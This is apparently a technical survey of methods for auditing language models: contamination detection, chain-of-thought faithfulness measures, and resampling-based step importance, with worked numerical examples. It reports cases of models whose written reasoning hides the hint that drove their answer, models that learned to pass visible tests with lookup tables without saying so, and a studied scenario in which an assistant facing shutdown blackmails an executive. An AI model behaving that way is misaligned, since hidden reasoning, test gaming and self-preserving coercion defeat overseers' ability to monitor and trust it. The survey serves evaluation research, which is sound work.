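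The form of the leak also affects detection. Shihab and colleagues trained a very small model on benchmark items in several forms and compared it with a model trained without them. Exact copies moved the average log-probability score by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and copies with shuffled words by 0.44. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect.

Audits of whole benchmarks have had mixed results. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Shihab et al., 2026) tested three methods on 25 models and reports that only 201 of 335 audit results were correct. One method gave false alarms when the comparison questions differed from the benchmark, and another had too little statistical power at typical benchmark sizes.

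*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir et al., 2025) introduces the third method, CoDeC, which places other examples from a dataset in front of each text and counts how often the text's average log-probability falls. Examples from an unfamiliar dataset usually help the model predict the text, whereas examples from a dataset it has memorised tend to interfere. CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 0.999 on models with known training data. It counts only the direction of each change, so uniformly smaller changes would not alter its score, although rounding and software noise could still reverse the smallest ones.

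CoDeC also responds to training on closely related data. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of the MMLU question set, the score was high for the remaining questions too. A high score can therefore suggest unusual familiarity with a type of benchmark, but *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* found the signal too coarse to establish whether a particular set of test questions had leaked.

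## Measuring chain-of-thought faithfulness with masked KL divergence

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the model's answer depends on the written reasoning. Monitoring a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought is unreliable when the reasoning is unfaithful. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. The model switches from A to C, but its reasoning hardly changes and never mentions the professor. The new answer came straight from the prompt, so someone reading the reasoning would miss the real cause.

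Early tests of faithfulness altered a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. Anthropic's *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it, and found that models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Anthropic later put hints into prompts and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged them. When the hint was information that the model had received in an unauthorised way, Claude acknowledged it 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%.

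Each of these tests needs a hint or an edit designed for the task. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) proposes measurements that need neither. Some compare answer probabilities using KL divergence, which can make them unreliable when the model assigns almost all the probability to one answer.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, information passes from P to C and from C to A. A shortcut leads directly from P to A. Jia and colleagues require three properties:

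- sufficiency: the reasoning contains enough information to determine the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low;
- completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero;
- necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

None of these implies the others. If a model settles on C because of the professor's remark and then writes a convincing argument for C, the reasoning is sufficient, but the model didn't need it. Completeness holds trivially if a model gives the same answer to every prompt, because the prompt then adds no information about the answer.

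To measure sufficiency, the evaluator gives the reasoning to a separate reference model q, because using the original model would be circular. The evaluator then calculates the entropy of q's answer, H_q(A | C). A low value means an outside reader could work out the answer from the reasoning.

### Blocking attention to the prompt or the reasoning

Measuring completeness and necessity requires withholding information from the model. Language models pass information between positions in a text through attention. For position i, the model computes a score zᵢⱼ for each earlier position j, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and combines the information at those positions according to the weights. Setting zᵢⱼ to −∞ makes the weight zero, so position i no longer receives information from position j. A mask is a set of these blocked connections.

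The evaluator proceeds in four steps:

1. Let the model write its reasoning and answer as usual, and keep the text fixed from then on.
2. Run the whole text through the model and record its probabilities at the answer positions. This gives p(A | P, C).
3. Run it again with attention from the answer to the prompt blocked. This gives p(A | C).
4. Unblock the prompt, block attention from the answer to the reasoning, and run it once more. This gives p(A | P).

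Two divergences follow, where DE stands for "direct effect":

KL-DE = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

KL-Nec = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

A high KL-DE suggests that the model took a shortcut from the prompt to its answer, and a high KL-Nec suggests that it needed its reasoning. Suppose the model normally gives its answer a probability of 0.90, but 0.85 without direct access to the prompt and 0.30 without the reasoning. With all other answers merged into one, KL-DE is 0.011 nats and KL-Nec is 0.79 nats, which both indicate faithful reasoning.

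The label p(A | C) is slightly misleading, because the network still had access to the prompt while it processed the reasoning. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, use the same kind of mask to make answers depend more on the reasoning. They note that it doesn't remove prompt information already stored in the network's internal states at the reasoning positions. The professor's remark could therefore affect the answer through those states without appearing in the text, and KL-DE would not detect this effect.

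### Gradient shares

Jia and colleagues also measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. Let L be the answer loss, which is the negative log-probability of the answer, and let eₜ be the embedding of token t, the list of numbers that represents the token at the network's input. The token's gradient size is

gₜ = ‖∂L / ∂eₜ‖

and the two measures are shares of the total:

Grad-DE = Σ gₜ over the prompt / Σ gₜ over all tokens

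Grad-Nec = Σ gₜ over the reasoning / Σ gₜ over all tokens

If the gradients add up to 2 for the prompt, 7 for the reasoning and 1 for the answer, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.7. Faithful reasoning should have a low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec.

The gradient is computed without a mask, so the model processes ordinary text. It also covers every route from the prompt to the answer, including the one through internal states, which KL-DE misses. Some of the prompt's influence on the answer is harmless. For example, if the reasoning concludes that "the second option" is right, the model has to look up that option's letter in the prompt.

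The sums also grow with the number of tokens. If 100 prompt tokens have gradients of 0.02 each and 1,000 reasoning tokens have gradients of 0.01 each, Grad-Nec is 0.83 (ignoring the answer tokens), even though each prompt token has twice the influence of a reasoning token. A model that writes longer reasoning can therefore get a higher Grad-Nec without relying on that reasoning more.

### The test on hinted science questions

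To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They added hints to the questions and kept only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

The entropy and gradient measures agreed with this order. Qwen3-8B had a lower H_q(A | C), a lower Grad-DE and a higher Grad-Nec. KL-Nec reversed the order and was higher for the model that acknowledged hints less often. The differences were statistically significant, including the KL-Nec difference in the wrong direction.

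Jia and colleagues attribute the reversal to an unidentified bias in KL-Nec. One possibility is that a model can mention a hint openly and still give the hinted answer with its reasoning blocked, which would make KL-Nec small. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) suggest another in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, where they warn that removing the reasoning disturbs some models more than others. A model trained intensively on one reasoning format may produce strange probabilities without it, which would inflate KL-Nec.

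Comparing one pair of models provides little evidence that any of the measures tracks faithfulness. A measure unrelated to faithfulness would still rank two models correctly half the time, and Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are nearly mirror images because they share a denominator. The significance tests, which compare values across questions, show that the two models differ on each measure, but the models' differences in size or training could be the reason.

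*Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on open reasoning models, notes that a judge may be able to detect something from a model's reasoning even when that reasoning doesn't accurately reflect the model's computation. According to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), faithfulness has no gold standard as long as nobody knows the model's true reasoning, so all current measures are proxies.

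### Evidence from training runs

The same researchers provide broader but less direct evidence. They trained models with GRPO and with four modified versions of it, each designed to weaken the shortcut from prompt to answer. Update Mask blocks attention from the answer to the prompt during the update. Gradient Mask keeps that attention but stops gradients from passing through it. CoT Gradient updates the weights using only gradients from the reasoning positions. FACT disturbs the prompt's internal states so that the model learns to depend on them less.

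In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often but seldom mentioned them. All four modified methods made it mention the guess much more often and also generally improved Grad-DE and Grad-Nec.

In another task, models received a faulty program and some visible tests, and had to return a corrected program. The reward depended only on the visible tests, and the models learned to cheat by returning a lookup table of the test inputs and their expected outputs. The 4-billion-parameter model passed almost all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. After ordinary GRPO, it almost never mentioned the lookup table in its reasoning. Update Mask, CoT Gradient and FACT made mentions of the cheating in the written reasoning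 much more common and also lowered Grad-DE, but Gradient Mask did neither.

The gradient measures agreed with the models' behaviour in more than one setting. This agreement would be more convincing if the training methods had nothing to do with gradients or attention, because a method that changes how the learning signal flows could directly affect a gradient measure.

### How KL-DE fails at low entropy

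On a checkpoint from the code-repair experiment, Jia and colleagues plotted KL-DE against the entropy of the answer with full context. KL-DE varied strongly with entropy, but in no consistent direction. Grad-DE varied much more smoothly over the same range. The 4-billion-parameter model's training used no KL penalty or entropy bonus and made 16 updates from each batch of responses. Jin and colleagues also found that entropy fell further with repeated updates.

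KL divergence can produce such a pattern even if the shortcut doesn't change. In the table, blocking the prompt always lowers the log-odds of the answer by 7, and only the starting confidence differs. All other answers count as one outcome.

| Probability of the answer with full context | Entropy (nats) | KL-DE (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 4.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 2.41 |
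| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.73 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

As entropy falls, KL-DE first rises and then drops to a small fraction of its peak. An evaluator comparing two checkpoints could conclude that the shortcut had nearly disappeared when the model had only become more confident.

This makes the reported failure plausible, but the direct evidence is one plot for one checkpoint. The model's actual dependence on the prompt may also have varied with entropy. When a model copies test cases from the prompt into a lookup table, it is nearly certain of each token. Other programs may be less predictable and depend on the prompt in other ways. Grad-DE's smoother curve doesn't rule this out, since nobody knows how much the model used the shortcut on each example.

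The plot also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because it covers only the trained checkpoint. Even without reinforcement learning, an answer can be nearly certain once the reasoning has reached a clear conclusion, as in the four-option example at the start. KL-DE compares probabilities at this point, after the reasoning has ended. Evaluators should therefore check the entropy of the answer given the reasoning, however the model was trained.

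### A KL measure that rises with uncertainty

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, provide independent evidence that KL-based measures are entangled with entropy. They divide the reasoning into steps and have a strong language model identify which earlier steps logically support the answer. Then they calculate two divergences, adding up the values for all answer tokens:

D₁ = D(p(A | question, all steps) ‖ p(A | question, supporting steps))

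D₂ = D(p(A | question, supporting steps) ‖ p(A | question))

The answer's unfaithfulness is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), the share of the answer's dependence on the reasoning that the supporting steps don't explain. The researchers calculate similar scores for each step and for the whole response.

They tested the measure by adding information to the prompt and telling the model not to mention it. When they gave Qwen3-30B-A3B its own earlier answer and said that an expert agreed, the unfaithfulness of the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. Unfaithfulness over the whole response did not rise. It did rise when they supplied an outline of the reasoning instead, most clearly on questions that require combining several facts, where it went from 26.0% to 32.8%. A KL-based measure can therefore detect hidden influence in the part of the response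 where it is expected.

But D₁ for the answer was strongly correlated with the answer's entropy, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.88 across all the models and datasets. The unfaithfulness score's rank correlation with entropy was between 0.33 and 0.80. Liu, Zhang and Lei take this to mean that models are less certain when their answers depend on steps outside the logical support. The correlations could also arise because the same small shift in the logits gives a smaller KL divergence when the model is more confident, and they are consistent with both explanations. Dividing by D₁ + D₂ only partly corrects for this effect of confidence, since D₂ may involve a complete change of answer and then doesn't shrink along with D₁. For reasoning steps further from the answer, the correlation between unfaithfulness and entropy weakened and sometimes reversed, so entropy doesn't determine the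 score everywhere.

### Do gradient shares avoid the problem?

The answer-loss gradient also shrinks as confidence rises. Let the answer be a single token a with probability p and logit z_a. Differentiating −ln p through the softmax gives

∂L / ∂eₜ = −(1 − p) · ∂(z_a − z̄) / ∂eₜ

Here z̄ is the probability-weighted average of the other tokens' logits, with the weights held fixed. When p rises from 0.7 to 0.999, the factor 1 − p falls from 0.3 to 0.001, so every gradient becomes 300 times smaller if the logits remain equally sensitive.

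The factor is the same for every input token, so it cancels when Grad-DE divides one sum by another. The ratio then depends only on the sensitivity of a logit difference, which gave the same result for a small shift at both confidence levels in the earlier comparison of measures. For a one-token answer, this is a good reason to prefer gradient shares to KL-DE.

For longer answers, the cancellation is incomplete. Each answer token k contributes a gradient with its own factor 1 − pₖ, so a few uncertain tokens can dominate, as they do in the log-probability of a whole text. If all logits are equally sensitive, one token with a probability of 0.5 can outweigh 199 tokens combined that each have a probability of 0.999. In code repair, where the answer is a whole program, Grad-DE may mostly reflect the few tokens the model was still unsure about.

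Numerical errors can also distort the share. If p rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of a one-token answer is zero everywhere and its share is 0/0. Calculating the loss in 32-bit arithmetic makes this much rarer. Smaller errors add up rather than cancel, because gₜ can't be negative. Over thousands of positions with no real influence, they raise the share of whichever part of the text is longer. A smooth Grad-DE curve doesn't rule out this bias.

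Gradients also describe only the effects of very small changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates saturation, where the gradient is nearly zero at the actual input even though the feature strongly affects the output. Taking shares removes the saturation caused by the final softmax, but saturation can also occur earlier in the network and may affect the prompt and the reasoning differently. One remedy is to add up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, but this takes many more calculations.

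Li and colleagues checked KL and gradient scores against a direct test of individual tokens. They replaced a token in a correct solution with the model's second choice, let the model finish the solution, and checked whether the answer became wrong. Across 500 solutions from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, both scores found more of the tokens whose replacement made the answer wrong than token entropy did, and the KL score did best throughout. Their gradient score differs from Grad-DE, and the base model had not been through reinforcement learning, but the result is still a reason not to assume that gradients are better regardless of the model's entropy.

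KL divergences can also serve in a ratio. In the arithmetic experiment, Jia and colleagues changed the professor's guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning and measured how far the answer distribution moved each time. They summarised the results as

(KL_reasoning − KL_prompt) / (KL_reasoning + KL_prompt)

which is positive if the answer follows the reasoning more than the prompt. Ordinary GRPO became increasingly negative during training. For small shifts, the factor p(1 − p) appears in every term and cancels. The ratio is meaningless if both divergences are within the range of software noise. Values of 0.000005 and 0.000001 give a confident-looking 0.67.

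### Inputs the model never met in training

Blocking attention lets the answer positions read the reasoning but not the question. This normally doesn't happen in training, so the model's probabilities may change because the input is unusual. Results from Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that this effect can be modest. They blocked attention from the answer to the question in Llama-3.1-8B, without any special training, and left the answer options visible. On a set of easy school science questions, accuracy was 93.4% with the mask and 92.2% without it. On a harder set, it was 84.4% with the mask and 86.2% without it. But accuracy only measures how many answers are correct, and the probabilities used to compute a KL divergence could have changed more.

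The choice of what to mask affects the measurement. On true-or-false questions, blocking the entire question can hide the statement the model has to judge. One specially trained model answered 76.6% correctly with 80% of the question's tokens blocked and 71.4% with all of them blocked. Similarly, masking the options of a multiple-choice question could produce a high KL-DE for perfectly faithful reasoning, if the reasoning refers to an option only by its content and the answer has to be a letter.

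An evaluator who can't set attention masks can delete the question from the text instead, but this measures something different, because the model then has to process the reasoning again without the question. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried both methods on the same specially trained model. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed 64% of its answers to the easy science questions when they masked the question, but only 37% when they deleted it.

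### Log-probability ratios and the opposite error

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues use log-probabilities instead of KL divergence. Let p₀ be the probability of the original answer after the original reasoning and p₁ its probability when the prompt tells the model not to reason. Their Necessity score is

(ln p₀ − ln p₁) / −(ln p₀ + ln p₁)

The score is near zero if the reasoning makes no difference and near 1 if the answer would be very unlikely without it. Substantivity has the same form but replaces the reasoning with text about an unrelated task. Paraphrasability rewords the reasoning and reverses the sign of the difference, so a strongly negative score suggests that the exact wording carries hidden information.

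To test the scores, the researchers deliberately trained flawed versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle. The first version received the correct answer in the prompt before writing its reasoning. The second replaced numbers and key terms with code words, and the third wrote about an unrelated problem before giving the right answer. Necessity detected the reasoning written after the fact, Paraphrasability detected the code words, and Substantivity detected the irrelevant text, although some of the signals weakened late in training. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train all these versions, so the tests don't cover models whose entropy has collapsed during reinforcement learning.

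Necessity overstates how much the reasoning matters when the model is nearly certain of its answer. If p₀ is 0.7 and p₁ is 0.6, the score is 0.18. If p₀ is 0.999 and p₁ is 0.99, the score is 0.82, although the model would almost always give the same answer without its reasoning. This happens because ln p₀ approaches zero as p₀ approaches 1, so the score approaches 1 for any fixed p₁ below 1. KL-Nec for the second case is only 0.007 nats. Two measures of the same property can thus give opposite impressions of a near-deterministic model, and reporting p₀ and p₁ themselves avoids the confusion.

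Faithfulness measures often disagree even without this problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that training a model to do better on one measure doesn't consistently improve its results on others.

### KL as a secondary measure and the reference-model variants

Jia and colleagues use the gradient shares as their main measures and KL-DE and KL-Nec as secondary ones. Computing gradients requires access to the network's weights, whereas the KL measures need only its output probabilities under different masks. This advantage is limited because companies that offer a model over the internet don't normally let users set attention masks.

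The reference-model variants get around this. The evaluator takes the prompt, reasoning and answer that the closed model produced and runs them through an open model q:

KL-DE_ref = D(q(A | P, C) ‖ q(A | C))

KL-Nec_ref = D(q(A | P, C) ‖ q(A | P))

KL-DE_ref tests whether an outside reader who has the reasoning learns anything more about the answer from the prompt. Both KL-DE_ref and KL-DE generally separated ordinary GRPO from the modified methods on the arithmetic problems. A high KL-DE_ref can reveal that the written reasoning omits something important, such as the professor's guess. But the closed model may not have used what it wrote even when the value is low, because a convincing argument composed after the fact would also let q predict the answer.

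KL-Nec_ref is harder to interpret. Its value is small when q can solve the problem from the prompt alone, even if the closed model needed its reasoning, and may be large when q can't, even if the closed model's answer was fixed before it generated any reasoning.

Using a reference model doesn't remove the low-entropy problem either. A reference model that hasn't been through reinforcement learning may spread its probability more widely, but it can still put almost all of it on C after the text "therefore the answer is C". Its entropy at the answer needs to be checked too, as well as that of the model under evaluation.

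## Measuring the importance of reasoning steps by resampling

Evaluators can also test whether a piece of reasoning matters by having the model write it again. They cut a response off partway through, let the model continue from that point many times, and compare the final answers. They need to be able to restart the model in the middle of its reasoning, but they don't need attention masks or gradients. Each rollout runs to its end, so evaluators compare distributions of final answers. Low token entropy alone doesn't invalidate the comparison, as long as the final answers vary.

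### Resampling importance and counterfactual importance

A simpler test is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that this test can miss important sentences. If the model needs a calculation that it always makes late in its reasoning, its forced answers are wrong at every earlier point, so the sentence that led to the calculation seems unimportant. They therefore let the model finish its reasoning each time.

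For a sentence Sᵢ, they sample 100 rollouts that start just after it and 100 that start just before it. In the second set, the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in place of Sᵢ. If p(A) is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence and p(A′) the distribution without it, resampling importance is

D(p(A′) ‖ p(A))

The new sentence often has the same meaning as the old one, in which case the rollout reveals little about what the sentence contributed. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the rollouts in which the two differ:

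D(p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A))

A small language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and resampled sentences.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five 6s, but the leading 6 needs only three. The share of rollouts with the correct answer, 19, rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer did not reveal this sentence's importance. Across 20 responses, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had higher counterfactual importance than calculations, but calculations had the largest effect on forced answers.

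Bogdan and colleagues selected problems and sentences for which the model's answers vary. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and picked ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They also left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. Few problems and sentences would meet these criteria for a model whose answer distribution has collapsed.

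### Ideas that reappear

A model that skips a sentence may write the same idea a few lines later, which hides the idea's influence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore require the idea to be absent from the whole of the new text:

D(p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A))

They call this counterfactual++ importance. To find suitable rollouts, they resample from the position of Sᵢ and look for the new sentence closest in meaning to Sᵢ. If it is too similar, they resample again from that sentence's position. The resilience of Sᵢ is the number of rounds its idea survives.

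They applied the method to a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company will shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher, whereas the original measure had given all types similar scores.

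### Too few different resamples

If a model writes much the same sentence in 95 of 100 rollouts, counterfactual importance compares the answers from the other five rollouts with those from 100. If an answer has a true probability of 0.70 after a different sentence, all five rollouts will give that answer 17% of the time. Collecting 50 rollouts with a different sentence would take about 1,000 rollouts, or 5,000 if the sentence differed in only 1% of them. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten of these differing rollouts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to using the measure in near-deterministic settings.

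Small samples also push the estimate up. If a sentence has no effect and K answers are all fairly common, the KL divergence calculated from n rollouts without the sentence and m rollouts with it averages roughly

½ (K − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

For two answers, this bias is 0.01 nats with 100 rollouts on each side and about 0.1 nats with only five on one side. In Bogdan and colleagues' experiments, the model replaced calculations with something different less often than it replaced plans or doubts. The bias therefore favours calculations and can't explain why planning sentences scored higher.

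The KL divergences for self-preservation sentences, 0.001 to 0.003 nats, are below this noise level. This may be because nearly all rollouts from the points where those sentences occurred already ended the same way, so no sentence there could have scored highly. But Macar and colleagues don't base their conclusion on KL divergence alone, since inserting self-preservation sentences also hardly changed the blackmail rate.

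If an evaluator uses the median similarity as the cut-off and recalculates it for each model, about half of all resamples count as different by definition, even when they are almost identical. Keeping the cut-off at 0.8 avoids this but may leave almost no rollouts to analyse.

### Smoothing the counts

The KL divergence is infinite if an answer appears in the rollouts without the sentence but never in those with it. The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small constant to every count. Suppose 100 rollouts without the sentence all give A, and 100 rollouts with it all give B. Adding 1 to each count turns 100 and 0 into 101 and 1, and the KL divergence is

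(100/102) · ln 101 = 4.52

Adding 0.01 instead gives 9.21. Both calculations use the same rollouts, and the constant stands in for a probability too small to estimate from 100 samples.

The table adds two less extreme cases. It also shows total variation, which needs no smoothing.

| Rollouts without the sentence | Rollouts with the sentence | KL, adding 1 | KL, adding 0.01 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
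| 100 A | 100 B | 4.52 | 9.21 | 1.00 |
| 70 A, 30 B | 100 A | 0.80 | 2.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 A | 100 A | 0.26 | 0.004 | 0 |

In the second row, the sentence settles the question in favour of A, as a turning point in the reasoning might, and using the smaller constant nearly triples its score. In the last row, every rollout gives the same answer, but adding 1 produces a score of 0.26 because an extra count changes a sample of five much more than a sample of 100. A collapsed model could easily produce such counts, so an evaluator might report a sentence as important even though no answer had changed.

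### Advantage

Du and colleagues replace KL divergence with a difference between two probabilities. Let s be the prompt and the reasoning so far, and a the next step. V(s) is the probability that a rollout from s reaches the answer of the original response, and Q(s, a) is the same probability once the step has been added. The step's advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This advantage applies to a single step, whereas the advantage in GRPO applies to a whole response. Du and colleagues estimate both probabilities from 50 rollouts. They also calculate a second version of the advantage that counts correct answers instead of answers that match the original.

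The paper's opening example is a geometry problem in which the model twice suspects a mistake. Although the two sentences look equally important, only the second changed the probability of reaching the final answer. It exposed a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

Advantage always lies between −1 and 1 and requires no smoothing. Its sign shows whether the step made the answer more or less likely, which KL divergence doesn't show. Macar and colleagues also used a signed difference when they studied yes-or-no decisions about job applicants. They picked a model whose decisions varied, because resampling depends on this variation.

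Advantage does not measure shifts in probability among the other answers. If the original answer is A and a step leaves its probability at 0.40 while B falls from 0.50 to 0.10 and C rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the advantage is zero but the total variation is 0.40. Du and colleagues regard such shifts as irrelevant, which is reasonable if the question is how the model reached A. Total variation is the better choice for an evaluator who wants to know whether a step changed the model's behaviour in any way.

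### How many rollouts are enough

With 50 rollouts at each point, a standard comparison of two neighbouring points can reliably detect only large jumps. Detecting a jump δ from a starting probability p, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about

n = 15.7 · p(1 − p) / δ²

rollouts at each point. In the hardest case, p = 0.5, 50 rollouts are enough for a jump of 0.28, and a jump of 0.1 needs about 392. Testing hundreds of steps separately also produces many false alarms.

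Du and colleagues therefore combine neighbouring points. They assume that V stays constant over stretches of a response and jumps between them. The changepoint algorithm PELT locates the jumps, with a penalty per jump set so that it finds a false jump in at most 2% of simulated flat sequences. They then pool all the rollouts in a stretch into one estimate, so a stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts. They call a step consequential if the jump has at least a 95% probability of exceeding 0.1 in either direction and the data locate it at that single step.

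The table compares the two approaches. The power figures come from simulations with 50 rollouts per point.

| True jump | Rollouts per point for a separate test, starting from 0.5 | Power of the changepoint method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 174 | 46–54% |
| 0.20 | 98 | 73–77% |
| 0.30 | 44 | 96% |

To check the labels on real responses, Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half. Steps that the changepoint method selected using one half met the same criterion in the other half 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% to 36% for steps selected by separate tests.

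The method's main weakness is that it can mistakenly attribute a gradual change to a single step. In a simulation where the probability rose steadily over five steps, it did so 81% of the time. Between 4% and 13% of real sequences looked gradual, and the share was highest in long responses. The method also misses jumps that reverse after one step, though these were rare.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Forking Fast* that most small jumps are noise. They sampled up to 1,000 rollouts at every token of a response and measured the total variation distance between separate subsets of them. This distance shrank almost exactly as one over the square root of the sample size, as independent sampling predicts. With hundreds of rollouts, the answer distribution changed smoothly except at a few forking points.

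Bigelow and colleagues' own changepoint method made estimates from 30 rollouts per point about as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from 100. It did not improve accuracy at 100 rollouts, and it was slightly less accurate than the raw data around the largest forks. Its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time, so they recommend using only the central estimates. They studied two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions.

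A length limit on rollouts can create false turning points, however many rollouts are sampled. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) examined "breakthroughs", points from which at least three of four short continuations solve a problem. With only four samples, a state with a true success rate of 50% passes that test 31% of the time. The token limit on the continuations was a bigger problem, because success could rise just because the remaining work now fitted within it. Bulut therefore compared each continuation with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model still had a breakthrough that neither this comparison nor a longer fresh attempt could explain. The token limit therefore needs to be high enough for rollouts to finish from the earliest point being compared.

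### Consequential steps and a planted cue

Du and colleagues mainly studied small Qwen3 models on six mathematics benchmarks. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.8% of steps were consequential on five of the benchmarks and 2.3% on the sixth. In thinking mode, where the model writes a much longer chain of thought, the share was about 0.5%. Length accounts for part of this difference, since 1.5 consequential steps are 2% of a 75-step chain but only 0.5% of a 300-step chain.

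Du and colleagues also tested the effect of a planted cue. They chose 100 posts from an online forum whose users had clearly judged the author to be in the wrong, and asked the model whether it agreed. A second version of the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. The model gave the expert's answer 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In the example they plot, the probability of the final answer was close to 1 from the beginning, and no reasoning step changed it.

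This suggests that the cue usually settled the answer in advance, though the reasoning may still have carried some of the cue's influence. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that another model had written after seeing a professor's hint and placed it after the same question without the hint. The reasoning never mentioned the hint, but the more of it they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. If the hint had stayed in the prompt and already made the answer nearly certain, the same sentences would have had an advantage close to zero.

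### What an advantage of zero means

The advantages along a response add up to 1 − V₀, where V₀ is the probability of the response's final answer before any reasoning. This is because Q(s, a) equals V at the point after the step, so each advantage is the change in V over one step, and V ends at 1 because the completed response always has its own answer. The advantages total 0.30 if V₀ is 0.70, but only 0.02 if training has raised V₀ to 0.98. In the second case, no step can pass the threshold of 0.1 unless the probability drops along the way and recovers. A collapsed answer distribution therefore leaves most responses without consequential steps, whether or not the model still uses its reasoning.

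A logically necessary step can also have zero advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression part by part and always gets it right. Each part is necessary, but V is 1 throughout because the model would write the necessary steps in any rollout. Du and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, since the step doesn't make the outcome any more predictable. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the answer depends on the reasoning needs a different test.

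Du and colleagues also found that, with thinking mode on, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. However, V₀ is the success rate of rollouts that include all the reasoning, so it is also 1 for a model that needs 20 lines of arithmetic and never makes a mistake. Making the model answer immediately would distinguish the two cases. If it can't answer correctly, the reasoning is necessary but reliable.

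*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) applies both kinds of check to decisions about whether to refuse a request. Continuations agreed almost completely after 20% of the thinking budget, and 70% to 97% of prompts had the same outcome with or without thinking. Most of these decisions did seem to be settled before much reasoning had taken place.

An advantage near zero may also reflect how predictable the step itself is. Suppose the model writes a particular step with probability π, and let Q′ be the average chance of reaching the original answer after all other possible steps. Then V = πQ + (1 − π)Q′, and subtracting this from Q gives

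A = (1 − π)(Q − Q′)

The difference Q − Q′ is the effect of writing this step instead of another. If π is 0.95, Q is 0.98 and Q′ is 0.38, the effect is 0.60, but the advantage is only 0.03. For a step with a probability of 0.999, the advantage cannot exceed 0.001. Dividing the advantage by 1 − π recovers the effect in theory, but it also magnifies the error. With 50 rollouts at each point, the standard error in this example grows from 0.04 to 0.73 because, as with counterfactual importance, too few rollouts contain a different step.

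A measured zero therefore means that the step didn't noticeably change the outcome compared with what the model would typically have written in its place. It doesn't establish that the step was unnecessary or that the model ignored it. It also doesn't rule out small effects, since 50 identical answers are still compatible with another answer having a probability of several per cent. Reporting V with each advantage helps distinguish steps that left the outcome uncertain (a zero at V = 0.5) from steps taken when the outcome was already settled (a zero at V = 1).

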